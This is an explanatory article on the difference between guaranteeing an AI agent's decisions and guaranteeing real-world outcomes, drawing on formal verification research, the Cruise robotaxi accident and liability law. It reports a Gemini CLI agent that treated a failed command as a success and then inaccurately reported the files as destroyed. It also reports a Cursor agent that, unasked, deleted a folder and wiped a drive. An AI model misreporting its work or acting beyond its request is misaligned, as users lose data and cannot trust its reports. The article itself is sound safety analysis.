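# Guarantees about an AI agent's intended actions and guarantees about real-world outcomes

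## What is the difference between guaranteeing an agent's decisions and guaranteeing outcomes?

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as steering a car, adjusting a satellite's orbit or organizing files on a laptop. A safety guarantee for such a program is a reasoned assurance that it will satisfy a stated property. Decision-level guarantees concern what the agent chooses, for example that it will never pick an action it classifies as unsafe. Outcome-level guarantees concern what then happens in the world outside the agent, for example that no car crashes and no file is lost. Engineers who verify robots and spacecraft have worked with this distinction for years, and it now matters to anyone who lets a language model run commands on a computer.

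### A file move that went wrong

Gemini CLI is a Google agent that carries out plain-English requests by issuing commands to the operating system. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware who is not a developer, was trying it out on 21 July 2025, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* (2025). Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

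WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes what happened next, based on Gupta's own account. The agent could not rename the folder it was in, so it proposed creating a new one and moving the files there. According to Gupta, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent went on to move the files as if it had worked. Gupta's analysis was that Windows renames a file instead of moving it when the destination does not exist, so every file received the same name and overwrote the one before, until only one remained. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the moves, which also failed. The agent then printed a long apology. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, drawing on a Mashable report, quotes it as blaming the loss on "gross incompetence".

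Much of this account did not hold up. Gupta had written the technical analysis with the help of AI, and readers on the programmers' forum Hacker News disputed it in a discussion reproduced on the site frontpage. They pointed out that Windows aborts a command that would move several files onto one name, and that it normally asks before overwriting anything. One reader suspected that the agent had created the folder after all, but not where its path seemed to indicate. The last comment quotes a later message from Gupta, who had searched the disk more thoroughly and found the files in the root of the C: drive, so they had been moved to the wrong place rather than destroyed. It remains unclear which command went wrong and how.

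Suppose Gemini CLI had come with a decision-level guarantee that the agent never issues a command it believes will destroy a file. That guarantee would have held in both versions of the story, because the agent believed the destination folder existed, and moving files into an existing folder is harmless as long as no names clash. An outcome-level guarantee that no file is ever destroyed would have failed in the first version and held by luck in the corrected one. A guarantee that the files end up in the folder the user named would have failed in both.

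The agent had already mistaken a failed operation for a success, and in its apology it also wrongly treated the files as destroyed. They were intact outside the project folder. The agent reported that its security settings kept it from searching there.

### From goal to effect

The terms for analysing such a case come from research on rational agents, which are programs that hold explicit reasons for what they do. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard scheme of beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). A belief is whatever the agent's internal state represents as true about itself, other agents or its surroundings, and it may be incomplete or wrong. A desire, or goal, is a state of affairs that the agent is to bring about. A plan specifies how to act given certain beliefs and goals, and an intention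 is a goal that the agent is pursuing and has selected a plan for. An action is what the agent then does, such as sending a signal to a motor or a command to an operating system. The outcome is the state of the world afterwards.

In the agent programming languages that Dennis and colleagues discuss, beliefs, goals and plans are explicit items in the program, and a verifier can inspect them. A language model has no such explicit items, and what serves as its beliefs and intentions is a separate question. The scheme still shows where a guarantee could have applied in the Gemini CLI case.

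| Link in the chain | In the Gemini CLI case | A guarantee that could attach here |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get the files into the folder Gupta named | The agent pursues no goal that the user did not set |
| Belief | The new folder exists | The agent counts a command as successful only after checking |
| Plan | Create the folder, then move the files | Every plan that moves files includes a look at the destination |
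| Intention | Reach the goal by that plan | The agent never commits to a plan that it believes will destroy files |
| Action | The command that moves everything | No command touches anything outside the project folder |
| Outcome | The files sit in the root of the C: drive | No file disappears, and all of them reach the named folder |

Every row above the last concerns the agent's decisions. Most of the trouble arises between action and outcome, and that gap can be surprisingly narrow. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a post on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes asking the built-in agent to move a folder to another disk. The move succeeded. The agent then tried, without being asked, to delete the empty folder left behind, but its command contained nested quotation marks, and the system interpreted it as a command to delete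 the whole drive. About 200 gigabytes were deleted in minutes. This would not have violated a guarantee that the agent never intends to delete a folder with anything in it. It would have violated a guarantee that the agent deletes only what the user asked it to delete, and would have done so before the command ran, when the agent decided to delete the empty folder.

Some damage involves no decision by the agent, so a guarantee about its decisions would not prevent it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists cases of lost and overwritten files, including one in which a fault in Gemini CLI's ordinary program code silently overwrote a user's edited settings file with an older copy.

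Machines that move have a further layer between action and outcome because they are hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous physical motion. When a spacecraft's fuel line ruptures, switching to another valve is a discrete decision, while holding the craft steady takes constant small corrections. Dennis and colleagues assign discrete decisions to a rational agent and the corrections to a conventional control system. Their guarantees cover only the agent, and they leave the thrusters' effect on the spacecraft to a separate analysis by control engineers.

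### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee of either kind consists of a property, a set of assumptions and a method for showing that the property holds under those assumptions. People who quote a guarantee tend to mention only the property.

To prove that an agent never issues a move unless its latest listing of the disk showed the destination folder, a verifier needs the agent's program and must assume that the computer runs it faithfully. This property can hold even if the listing is wrong, because it concerns only what the agent was shown. Proving that no move ever misplaces a file requires further assumptions. The listing must be correct, and the path must mean the same thing to the agent and to the operating system, which it may not have done in Gupta's case. No other program may remove the folder between the check and the move, and the move command must work as documented. Each of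 these is an environment assumption, a stated condition on the world under which the guarantee holds. Dennis and colleagues warn that when someone verifies an agent together with a model of its surroundings, such conditions end up deep inside the model, where users, and sometimes the modellers themselves, no longer see them. This is one of their reasons for verifying decisions separately.

A verifier may write a mathematical proof or use model checking, which automatically explores every possible run of a program or model to see whether a property holds in all of them. Dennis and colleagues apply model checking to the agent's actual program where they can. They first work out what kinds of information could reach the agent from outside, then have the checker try every combination, so that the result holds whatever information arrives. This requires checking a very large number of cases, but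 it can show before launch that an agent will never issue a certain command. A runtime monitor is a program that checks actions or events while the system runs and can block or correct them, including commands the agent has already issued.

### Always, eventually, and believes

Temporal logic, the usual language for such properties, makes statements about whole runs of a system and has two basic operators. The formula □p means that p is true at every future moment, and ◇p means that p is true at some future moment. With them one can write the two classic kinds of property:

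- a safety property, □¬bad: something bad never happens;
- a liveness property, ◇good: something good eventually happens.

A monitor can detect a violation of a safety property at the moment it happens, such as when a file is overwritten. It can never detect a violation of a liveness property such as "the file eventually arrives", because the file might still arrive later. Adding a deadline makes a violation detectable, but "the file arrives within ten seconds" is a safety property.

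All of this is about the world. To speak about the agent, Dennis and colleagues add an operator B for what the agent believes, and the outcome-level formulas turn into decision-level ones:

| | About the world | About the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | □¬bad | □B¬bad |
| Liveness | ◇good | ◇B good |

□B¬bad means that at every moment the agent believes nothing bad is the case. Checking this requires only the agent's program and the information that could reach it, whereas checking □¬bad, which means that nothing bad is ever the case, requires some description of the world, such as its disks, roads or orbits.

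Dennis and colleagues also paraphrase the formula as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is slightly weaker than the formula itself. The formula requires the agent to believe that all is well. An agent with no opinion about whether a folder exists satisfies the paraphrase, because it never believes the folder is missing, but it doesn't satisfy the formula. The formula is the safer requirement for an agent about to move someone's files.

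The Gemini CLI case shows how much an agent's beliefs can differ from what happens in the world. Let "bad" stand for "a file has been destroyed" and "good" for "the files are in the named folder". The agent came to believe "good" within a few steps, so ◇B good was true, but the files never got there during the session. The reverse happened with safety. No file was destroyed, so nothing violated □¬bad, but □B¬bad failed at the end, when the agent concluded that it had lost everything.

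That last failure shows a difference between the formula □B¬bad and the idea behind it. Dennis and colleagues mainly want to show that an agent "never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe". This is a condition on choices, which one could write as □(choose(a) → ¬B unsafe(a)), meaning that whenever the agent chooses an action a, it does not believe a to be unsafe. Gupta's agent seems to have met this condition throughout. The formula □B¬bad is stricter, since an agent violates it merely by learning of an accident that it had no part in. A verifier who uses this formula must therefore either define "bad" as something that depends on the agent's own choices or add an assumption about what news can reach the agent.

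### Sound decisions and good outcomes

A decision is sound with respect to a property when the chosen action would satisfy that property if the agent's beliefs were true. Whether a decision is sound doesn't determine whether the outcome satisfies the property. In the table, a cook is making dinner for a guest with a nut allergy, and the property is that the guest eats no nuts.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
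|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | The cook reads the label on a sauce, finds no nuts listed and serves it. The guest is fine. | The cook reads the same label, but the factory has left nuts off the list. The guest falls ill. |
| **Unsound decision** | The cook believes that the sauce contains nuts and serves it anyway. It contains none, and the guest is fine. | The cook believes that the sauce contains nuts and serves it anyway. The guest falls ill. |

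A guarantee about an agent's decisions does not imply a guarantee about outcomes, nor does the second imply the first. Suppose a cook never serves anything he believes contains nuts, but works in a town where labels are unreliable. The guarantee about his decisions holds at every dinner, and guests still fall ill. If a reckless cook works in a kitchen that never contains nuts, no guest can be harmed by them, whatever the cook believes or chooses. Here the outcome is guaranteed but the decisions are not. To get from □B¬bad (the agent always believes nothing is wrong) to □¬bad (nothing is ever wrong), one needs the extra premise □(B¬bad → ¬bad), which says that whenever the agent believes nothing is wrong, nothing is. Accurate labels would make this premise true for the careful cook, so his guests would be safe.

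Some software safeguards also guarantee an outcome, and they work equally well whether or not the agent's decisions are sound. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes an agent that deleted a backup folder while tidying up, and with it the history of a project. The history was recoverable only because the file system kept snapshots. Several of the Hacker News readers recommended the same kind of protection to Gupta, suggesting that he run the agent in a sealed-off environment or save a copy of everything before each request, so that its mistakes wouldn't matter much.

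Soundness as defined so far is a lenient standard, because it accepts the agent's beliefs regardless of how the agent formed them. By that standard, the decision to move Gupta's files was sound. But WinBuzzer, following Gupta, traces the failure to a missing "read-after-write" check, which would have looked at the disk to see whether the folder existed. Anyone who thinks an agent should make such a check before touching someone's files will call the decision careless. This stricter standard requires the agent to act only on beliefs it has checked. It still applies to the decision rather than the outcome, because a verifier can test whether the agent checked its beliefs without knowing what is really on the disk.

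A sound decision is also different from a kind motive. A cook who hates the guest but checks every label for fear of a lawsuit makes a sound decision each time. It is an unsound decision to serve the guest nut cake in the hope that a small slice will do no harm, even if the cook is fond of the guest. In □B¬bad, "bad" covers only what someone has defined it to cover. If it is defined as destroying files, an agent that copies a user's private letters to a stranger satisfies the formula, as long as it leaves the originals in place.

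## Why guarantee decisions when outcomes are what matter?

Passengers want a driverless car that doesn't crash, and few care what its software believes. The main case for still guaranteeing decisions comes from two works by overlapping groups of computer scientists. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) presents it for general readers, and Dennis and colleagues give a longer technical version. Both recommend proving that an agent never knowingly chooses something that leads to a bad situation. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* expresses this roughly as B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬Iφ, which means that if the agent believes achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

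### Five premises

The argument starts from Fisher, Dennis and Webster's claim that engineers can make models of the real world more and more precise but never perfect, so nobody can say for certain what an action will bring about. A civil engineer might answer that a guarantee doesn't need a perfect model. A bridge designer assumes a maximum load and proves that the bridge will carry anything lighter, without predicting every lorry. A verifier could likewise use a crude model that allows for everything the world might do.

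Such a model also allows for mishaps that the agent could not prevent. In one of the paper's examples, a satellite should stay on a particular path. The verifiers could not prove that the satellite always believes it is on the path, because something might knock it off, and ruling that out would be "an impossibly strong assumption about the environment". They could prove that once the satellite notices it has left the path, it will intend to return. The bridge engineer's method works where someone can state the worst case and justify it. Some researchers want to extend the method to open surroundings, but the worst case is much harder to state for a city street than for a bridge.

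A car on a road can be in infinitely many positions, but an agent's choices are finite. The agent in these systems rarely handles exact sensor values. Other software alerts it when a value crosses a threshold, so most of what it receives is a yes or a no. Ten such alerts can combine in 1,024 ways, and a model checker can go through them all. But the alerts are finite only because another component has already sorted the world into a few categories, and it may have done so wrongly. Dennis and colleagues can reply that their proof doesn't assume perfect sensors, since it also covers what the agent does when an alert is false. Even so, someone could still get hurt because an alert was false.

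The third premise is that models of the world hide assumptions from users. This could be called a documentation problem, since a careful verifier could list every assumption. Proofs about decisions have hidden assumptions too, because somebody has to define which situations count as unsafe. But a verifier who starts with decisions can add assumptions about the world one at a time, in plain view. Fisher, Dennis and Webster do this for a robot that searches rubble for survivors. They first prove that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. They then assume that the sensors detect people accurately and the motors work, and conclude that the robot will find the person or the area really is empty. A reader who distrusts the sensors can still accept the first result.

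The fourth premise is that people usually judge the human whom the agent replaces, such as a pilot or driver, by whether the decision was competent given the information available. Fisher, Dennis and Webster call a person's behaviour safe if the person has considered all the information available to them and has competently made the safest decision they consider possible. When authorities certify an aircraft, they normally assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe. For an agent, a verifier can replace that assumption with a proof. Fisher, Dennis and Webster take some of their standards for human pilots from the British Rules of the Air, under which two aircraft approaching head-on must both turn right, and check that an agent for unmanned aircraft complies with them.

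This is a real advantage, since nobody can inspect a pilot's intentions in advance. But aviation authorities also test a pilot's eyesight and skill, and pilots bring common sense to situations that no rule covers. An agent with good intentions but poor eyesight therefore couldn't replace a pilot. To allow for this, the paper divides the assessment in two. One analysis shows whether the system makes correct choices given its beliefs, and the other shows how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. The paper carries out only the first. Fisher (2019), in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, similarly distinguishes a robot's reliability from its "beneficiality", meaning that it is trying to help people and not to harm them.

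One reason to guarantee the agent's decisions separately is that engineers can analyse the control system beneath it with well-established mathematics. Dennis and colleagues therefore assume that someone else has supplied theorems about what each action does. This keeps every proof manageable and lets a team change the agent without analysing the control system again. However, every part can pass its own test while the whole system fails. The standard remedy is assume-guarantee contracts, which state what each component guarantees and under what assumptions. If the agent's guarantee assumes accurate collision reports, another component has to guarantee their accuracy. Engineers will find a mismatch when they combine the contracts, provided that someone wrote the assumption down.

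Besides these practical premises, Fisher, Dennis and Webster give a moral reason for guaranteeing decisions. A robot that knowingly causes danger may be worse than one that causes it by accident, and they note that few safeguards could protect people from a "vindictive" robot. A proof about an agent's choices rules out knowingly causing harm, so if a verified agent does cause harm, its beliefs were not accurate enough and it was, in their word, "innocent". The driverless car that dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco seems to have been innocent in this sense.

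### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who had stopped in the road while crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of an empty driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) later published a partly redacted analysis it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. The table uses Exponent's timeline, in seconds from the moment the taxi hit the pedestrian.

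| Time | In the street | In the taxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | Predicts that neither will enter the taxi's path |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane | Tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.25 | The taxi is travelling at about 19 mph | Detects occupied space ahead and sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a collision on the side |
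| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath | Does not accept the place as a stopping place |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off, dragging her | Starts a manoeuvre to pull over |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the taxi's motion | Traction control reacts |
| 5.8 | The taxi is still moving | Notices that one wheel has turned by a different amount from the rest, and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops after about 20 feet | Is not tracking a pedestrian |

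The taxi moved a second time because its software had two facts wrong. The software located collisions using its record of nearby objects from just before the impact. The pedestrian was lying so close to the taxi that its laser sensors detected only one raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and registered a side impact. Its response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane, which was milder than the emergency stop it made after a frontal impact. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it drove off to find a better place to stop.

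Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. If the pedestrian had been beside the taxi and there had been another lane between it and the kerb, pulling over would not have dragged anyone. The decision was therefore sound by the lenient standard that takes an agent's beliefs as given. The accident also shows that limiting an agent to a finite set of choices helps little. The software could place a collision in only four locations (front, rear, left and right), and a verifier could easily have checked the response to each. The error occurred earlier, when the software assigned the pedestrian to the wrong location.

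But an attentive human driver would have done better than the taxi. Exponent concluded that such a driver would have known "that an impact of some sort had occurred" and would not have driven on without investigating. The driver wouldn't have needed to know whether the impact was at the front or the side. The taxi had detected that it hit something, and that was reason enough to remain stopped.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) makes this criticism in more detail. The taxi moved again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who could see through its cameras, but by the time they connected, the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have needed the staff's permission to move again. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian in the first impact too, while Koopman stresses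 that the taxi could have avoided her completely by braking the moment she landed in its lane. They agree that a careful driver would have stopped to look before moving again.

Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. According to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise described the defect as pulling over when the car should have remained stationary. In a later collision in Santa Monica, by contrast, a remote worker was involved before the car moved off. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that a driverless Waymo car hit a student, who fell and then walked to the kerb. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. The remote worker called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the side of the road. The cause of that collision is still under investigation.

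### Innocence by not looking

The Cruise taxi had gathered information and misread it. An agent can also satisfy the rule □(choose(a) → ¬B unsafe(a)) by gathering no information. If it has no beliefs about what is under the car, it never believes that moving is unsafe, so it can drive anywhere without breaking the rule. A developer could even make the rule easier to prove by removing a sensor.

One repair is to demand a positive belief, □(choose(a) → B safe(a)), so that an agent that knows nothing may do nothing. This fails if the agent believes by default that everything is safe. A better repair is to specify how the agent must inform itself. For a car after a collision, one could require

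□((choose(move) ∧ B collision) → B checked),

which means that a car that believes it has had a collision never chooses to move unless it also believes that someone or something has checked around and beneath it. The program must form the belief "checked" only after a definite event, such as a message from a remote operator who has looked at the camera images. A verifier can establish all this from the program and its possible inputs, so it is still a decision-level guarantee. It would have applied to the Cruise taxi, whose software had registered the collision correctly and was wrong only about where it was.

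The standard that Fisher, Dennis and Webster set for humans covers all the information a person has access to. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the taxi's side cameras the whole time. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. The taxi had access to the decisive information and failed to use it, so it fell short of the human standard even though it may have satisfied the formula. To make the formula match that standard, a verifier has to add duties to look and to use what the agent sees.

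Looking first also has drawbacks. Cars like the Cruise taxi pull over because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Koopman recounts that even before the accident, San Francisco was at odds with Cruise over taxis that obstructed traffic and emergency crews. Cars that waited for a human after every scraped mirror would cause more of these obstructions, and an agent that must be certain before it acts may never act. Someone therefore has to decide how much an agent must find out before it is allowed to act.

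### What is best and what is best on the evidence

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about whether a person ought to do what is in fact best or what is best given the evidence. Frank Jackson gave the standard example in a 1991 article in the journal *Ethics*. A doctor named Jill is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

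Suppose, for illustration, that a complete cure is worth 10, partial relief 8 and death −1,000, and that drug A is certain to bring partial relief, as in the table.

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drug B | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| Drug C | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |

Jill should clearly prescribe drug A, even though she knows it is not the best drug for John. If people ought to do what is in fact best, then a good doctor in her position would knowingly do wrong. Jackson concludes that the "ought" that guides action depends on how likely the various results are from the agent's point of view at the time.

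Defenders of the opposing view, which G. E. Moore held early in the twentieth century, have good replies. A colleague who knows that B is the cure would tell Jill that she ought to prescribe B. Jill would take this as the answer to her original question, which suggests that she was asking about the facts and not about her evidence. Peter Graham also defends this view by arguing that a conscientious person will sometimes choose an act she knows is slightly wrong to avoid the risk of doing something terribly wrong. That would explain why Jill is right to play safe by prescribing drug A, even though it isn't what she ought to prescribe.

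Derek Parfit thought that "ought" has several senses, one relative to the facts, one to the evidence and one to the person's beliefs. Among guarantees, the first corresponds to an outcome-level guarantee, the second to a duty to look before moving, and the third to the formula about what the agent believes. The two camps also agree about what Jill should do when nobody can tell her more. This favours decision-level rules for designing an agent, because an agent can only follow a rule whose conditions it can detect. The facts still matter, since Jill uses her evidence to judge what they are and would happily exchange it for her colleague's.

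The example also shows a gap in the formula. Jill thinks drug B is as likely to cure John as to kill him, so she doesn't believe that it will kill him. A rule against choosing what she believes will lead to something bad would let her prescribe it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose a stricter rule as future work, under which an agent should never pick an option if it thinks another carries a lower risk of ending badly. This excludes both B and C. They add that the rule should account for how serious each bad situation is, which an agent needs if every option carries some risk.

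The same arithmetic measures how much an agent should find out. Suppose a blood test could show which drug is the cure. Jill could then prescribe it for a value of 10 instead of 8, so the test is worth doing if the delay or discomfort it causes lowers the value by less than 2. A car that has just hit someone should likewise weigh the danger and obstruction of standing in a traffic lane until somebody has looked underneath against the harm it would do if a person were there, multiplied by the probability that one is. That product is large after a collision with a pedestrian whom the car can no longer detect.

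None of this comforts the person who gets hurt. The woman under the taxi had the same injuries whether or not its software was at fault. A supporter of decision-level guarantees can reply that a promise about choices is worth making because it removes one source of harm, and that nobody can honestly promise to remove the others. That is true of promises to prevent harm, but a company can also promise to pay for harm that does occur, and the law sometimes makes it pay even if it promised nothing.

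### Negligence and product liability

Negligence law sets a standard for conduct. A person who causes harm is liable if a reasonable person would have acted differently, so a driver who took every sensible precaution and still hit a child generally owes nothing. A claim also requires harm, so a careless driver who hits nobody owes nothing either. The standard is stricter than the formula's definition of innocence. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) explains that people must take reasonable care whatever they know or intend. For example, a cook who never reads labels can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know the sauce contained nuts.

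Strict product liability doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer behaved reasonably. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly extends this liability to software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The rules cover products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made this start date one day earlier. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

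Under the directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Courts may presume the defect or the causal link where the technical complexity of an AI system would make it excessively difficult to prove. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by the expectations of the public at large, and a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable danger in the instructions. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

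Proving that an agent never chose what it believed to be unsafe would therefore not be enough to protect its manufacturer. A car that misjudges where it has hit someone could be defective even if each of its decisions was sound, because the sensors and the software that interprets them are parts of the same product. The manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product where the public interest justifies it.

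The European Union also counts the destruction of digital files as damage, but only if the owner doesn't use them for professional purposes. A programmer whose agent wipes a disk of work files would get nothing for them under these rules. Deletion also isn't always a loss, since an owner who can restore the files from a backup at no cost may have nothing to be compensated for.

Much of American law makes liability depend on what someone intended or knew, but Ayres and Balkin hold that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do. If courts applied such rules unchanged, a company could avoid liability by having a program do what an employee used to do. Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies. Where the law needs an intention, courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require recklessness, knowledge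 or purpose from a human, courts should instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. They would keep stricter standards, such as those for trustees and other fiduciaries, as strict as they are for humans.

Ayres and Balkin give the example of a language model that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. An American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It makes no sense to look for that state of mind in a model, so Ayres and Balkin would treat the model like a badly designed product. They also explain why state of mind matters when the speaker is human. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required proof of the defendant's state of mind because people who fear punishment for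 an honest mistake may keep silent when they have a right to speak. That reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and doesn't fear punishment.

This weakens the comparison with a human operator, which partly supports the case for decision-level guarantees. If we excuse honest human mistakes to protect human freedom, that leniency doesn't carry over to a machine. A verifier can still find the intentions that Dennis and colleagues verify, because they are entries in a program, whether or not they resemble human intentions. Under the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin favour, a proof about those entries would not excuse the harm, but a developer could offer it as evidence of careful design. Its weight would depend on whether a reasonable developer would also have tested the sensors and made the agent look before it moved.

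In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would give an agent's own aims a larger role. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and formed their own strategies, and they set out factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without recognising the system as a legal person. If courts adopted this approach, evidence of what an agent was trying to do could affect liability directly. A decision-level guarantee would then be relevant both to what the agent intended and to whether its developers had taken care.

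## How is a guarantee about an agent's decisions proved?

Proving something about an agent's decisions is easiest when its program includes explicit reasons for them. Dennis and colleagues write their agents in Gwendolen, a programming language with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan has a trigger, which is an event such as a new goal or a new belief; a guard, which lists what the agent must believe for the plan to apply; and a body, which lists what the agent then does. In an example from Fisher, Dennis and Webster, an agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food. Its plan is to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and add the belief that it has eaten.

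The agent adds that last belief because the plan contains an instruction to add it. Other software does the buying and eating, and nothing in the plan checks whether either action succeeded. Gemini CLI similarly assumed that its new folder was where it expected.

### From sensor readings to a list of inputs

The guard of a plan is either true or false, so the streams of numbers from sensors have to be converted before a guard can use them. In the satellites that Dennis and her co-workers programmed, an abstraction layer converts them. It receives the fuel pressure, current and voltage of each thruster, and if the pressure in the output line drops below 1, it gives the agent the belief that the thruster is broken. It also gives the agent the belief "close to position" if the satellite's coordinates are close enough to its assigned position.

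In the abstraction layer, a special symbol marks every instruction that adds or removes one of the agent's incoming beliefs, so the verifier can list all the inputs by reading the code. Dennis and colleagues made this list by hand and would like to automate the step, because the proof doesn't cover any input the verifier misses.

For the proof, a small program replaces the sensors, the control system and the outside world. Each time the agent requests information, this program returns a random selection from the list. A model checker splits the run at every random choice and follows all the branches, whereas an ordinary test would follow only one.

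A later overview by Louise Dennis alone, also titled *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives the smallest example. A robot has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and another to follow a path if it believes there is a path. It can hold either belief, both or neither, so the checker examines four cases. If the programmer has mistakenly given the path plan priority, the robot behaves correctly in three of them, but when it believes there is both an obstacle and a path, it follows the path instead of stopping. Dennis reports that the method typically finds mistakes in how a program handles several events at once.

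The checker, AJPF, runs the agent's actual program instead of a simplified model of it. It extends Java PathFinder, which explores Java programs by controlling the virtual machine they run on. If some run violates the property, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample. Running the actual program avoids having to translate it into another notation and risk changing it, but the search is much slower than ordinary model checking.

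A proof that uses random inputs still relies on assumptions. In the satellite study, the verifiers treat reasoning as instantaneous, so the inputs change only when the agent acts. The proof therefore doesn't cover information that arrives while the agent is reasoning.

### What the operators mean

AJPF's property language combines "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) with five operators that refer to the agent and its surroundings.

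| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| **B** f | f follows from the agent's stored beliefs and its rules for drawing conclusions |
| **G** f | f is one of the agent's goals |
| **I** f | f is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it |
| **A** f | f was the last action to change the environment, and this agent performed it |
| **P** f | f is something perceptible that holds in the environment, for example in a simulation |

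The checker evaluates the first three by looking at the agent's data, so whether the agent intends something is as definite a question as whether a list contains a certain entry. During verification, the environment is usually the small program that supplies random inputs, so P usually doesn't describe real-world outcomes, even though it looks like an operator for them.

### The robot on a grid

The robot that searches rubble for survivors shows how a proof about beliefs becomes a proof about the world. Dennis and colleagues verified a version in which the robot searches a three-by-three grid for one buried person, whom it can detect only from the same square. The robot picks an unchecked square and goes there. If it believes it sees a human, it records that it has found someone and messages a second robot. Otherwise, it marks the square as empty and picks another.

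The robot's only input is whether it sees a human, so the checker tries both answers every time. One of the results is

□¬B human → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2)),

which means that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe, for each of the nine squares, that it is in that square. The property language has no way to say "for every square", so the verifiers listed all nine. The result holds for this grid and would need a new check for a larger one.

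This formula is only about beliefs. The program adds the belief that the robot is in the next square just before it orders the motors to go there, and no sensor reports the robot's position. A robot with jammed wheels would therefore satisfy the formula, because the program would record that it had been in nine squares even though it hadn't moved.

To conclude anything about the person in the rubble, the verifiers add three assumptions:

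- **The sensors are correct.** At every moment, the robot believes it sees the human if and only if they are in the same square.
- **Movement is correct.** At every moment, the robot believes it is in a given square if and only if it is there.
- **The human stays still.** There is one square that the human is in at every moment.

They want to prove that the robot eventually finds the human, meaning that the two are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the human. The proof can go as follows.

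1. Suppose the robot never believes it sees the human.
2. By the model-checked result, it eventually believes it is in each of the nine squares, including the one with the human.
3. Since movement is correct, it is then really in that square.
4. Since the human stays still, the human is there too.
5. Since the sensors are correct, the robot believes it sees the human, which contradicts step 1.
6. So at some moment the robot does believe it sees the human. Since the sensors are correct, they are then in the same square, and the robot has found the human.

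The verifiers also confirmed the result for the nine squares with an automatic theorem prover, the Logics Workbench. They gave it a separate symbol for each belief and each fact, such as "ba00" for the robot's belief that it is in the corner square and "ar00" for the fact that it is there. The symbols don't show that one is a belief about the other, so the prover can connect them only through the assumptions.

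Without the third assumption, step 4 fails. Suppose the person is lying in the last square on the robot's route and crawls into the first while the robot is checking the fifth. The robot never returns to a square it has marked as empty, so it finishes its round, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. That conclusion is false, even though the robot's sensors and motors worked correctly, it followed its program, and each square was empty when the robot marked it.

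The second assumption, by contrast, is stronger than necessary. It is false during every move, because the robot believes it has arrived before its wheels turn. The proof would also work with the weaker assumption that whenever the robot believes it is in a square, it eventually gets there. An engineer could justify this by showing that the robot completes each move before ordering the next. Writing assumptions as formulas makes it possible to notice problems like this.

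### Intending to free someone

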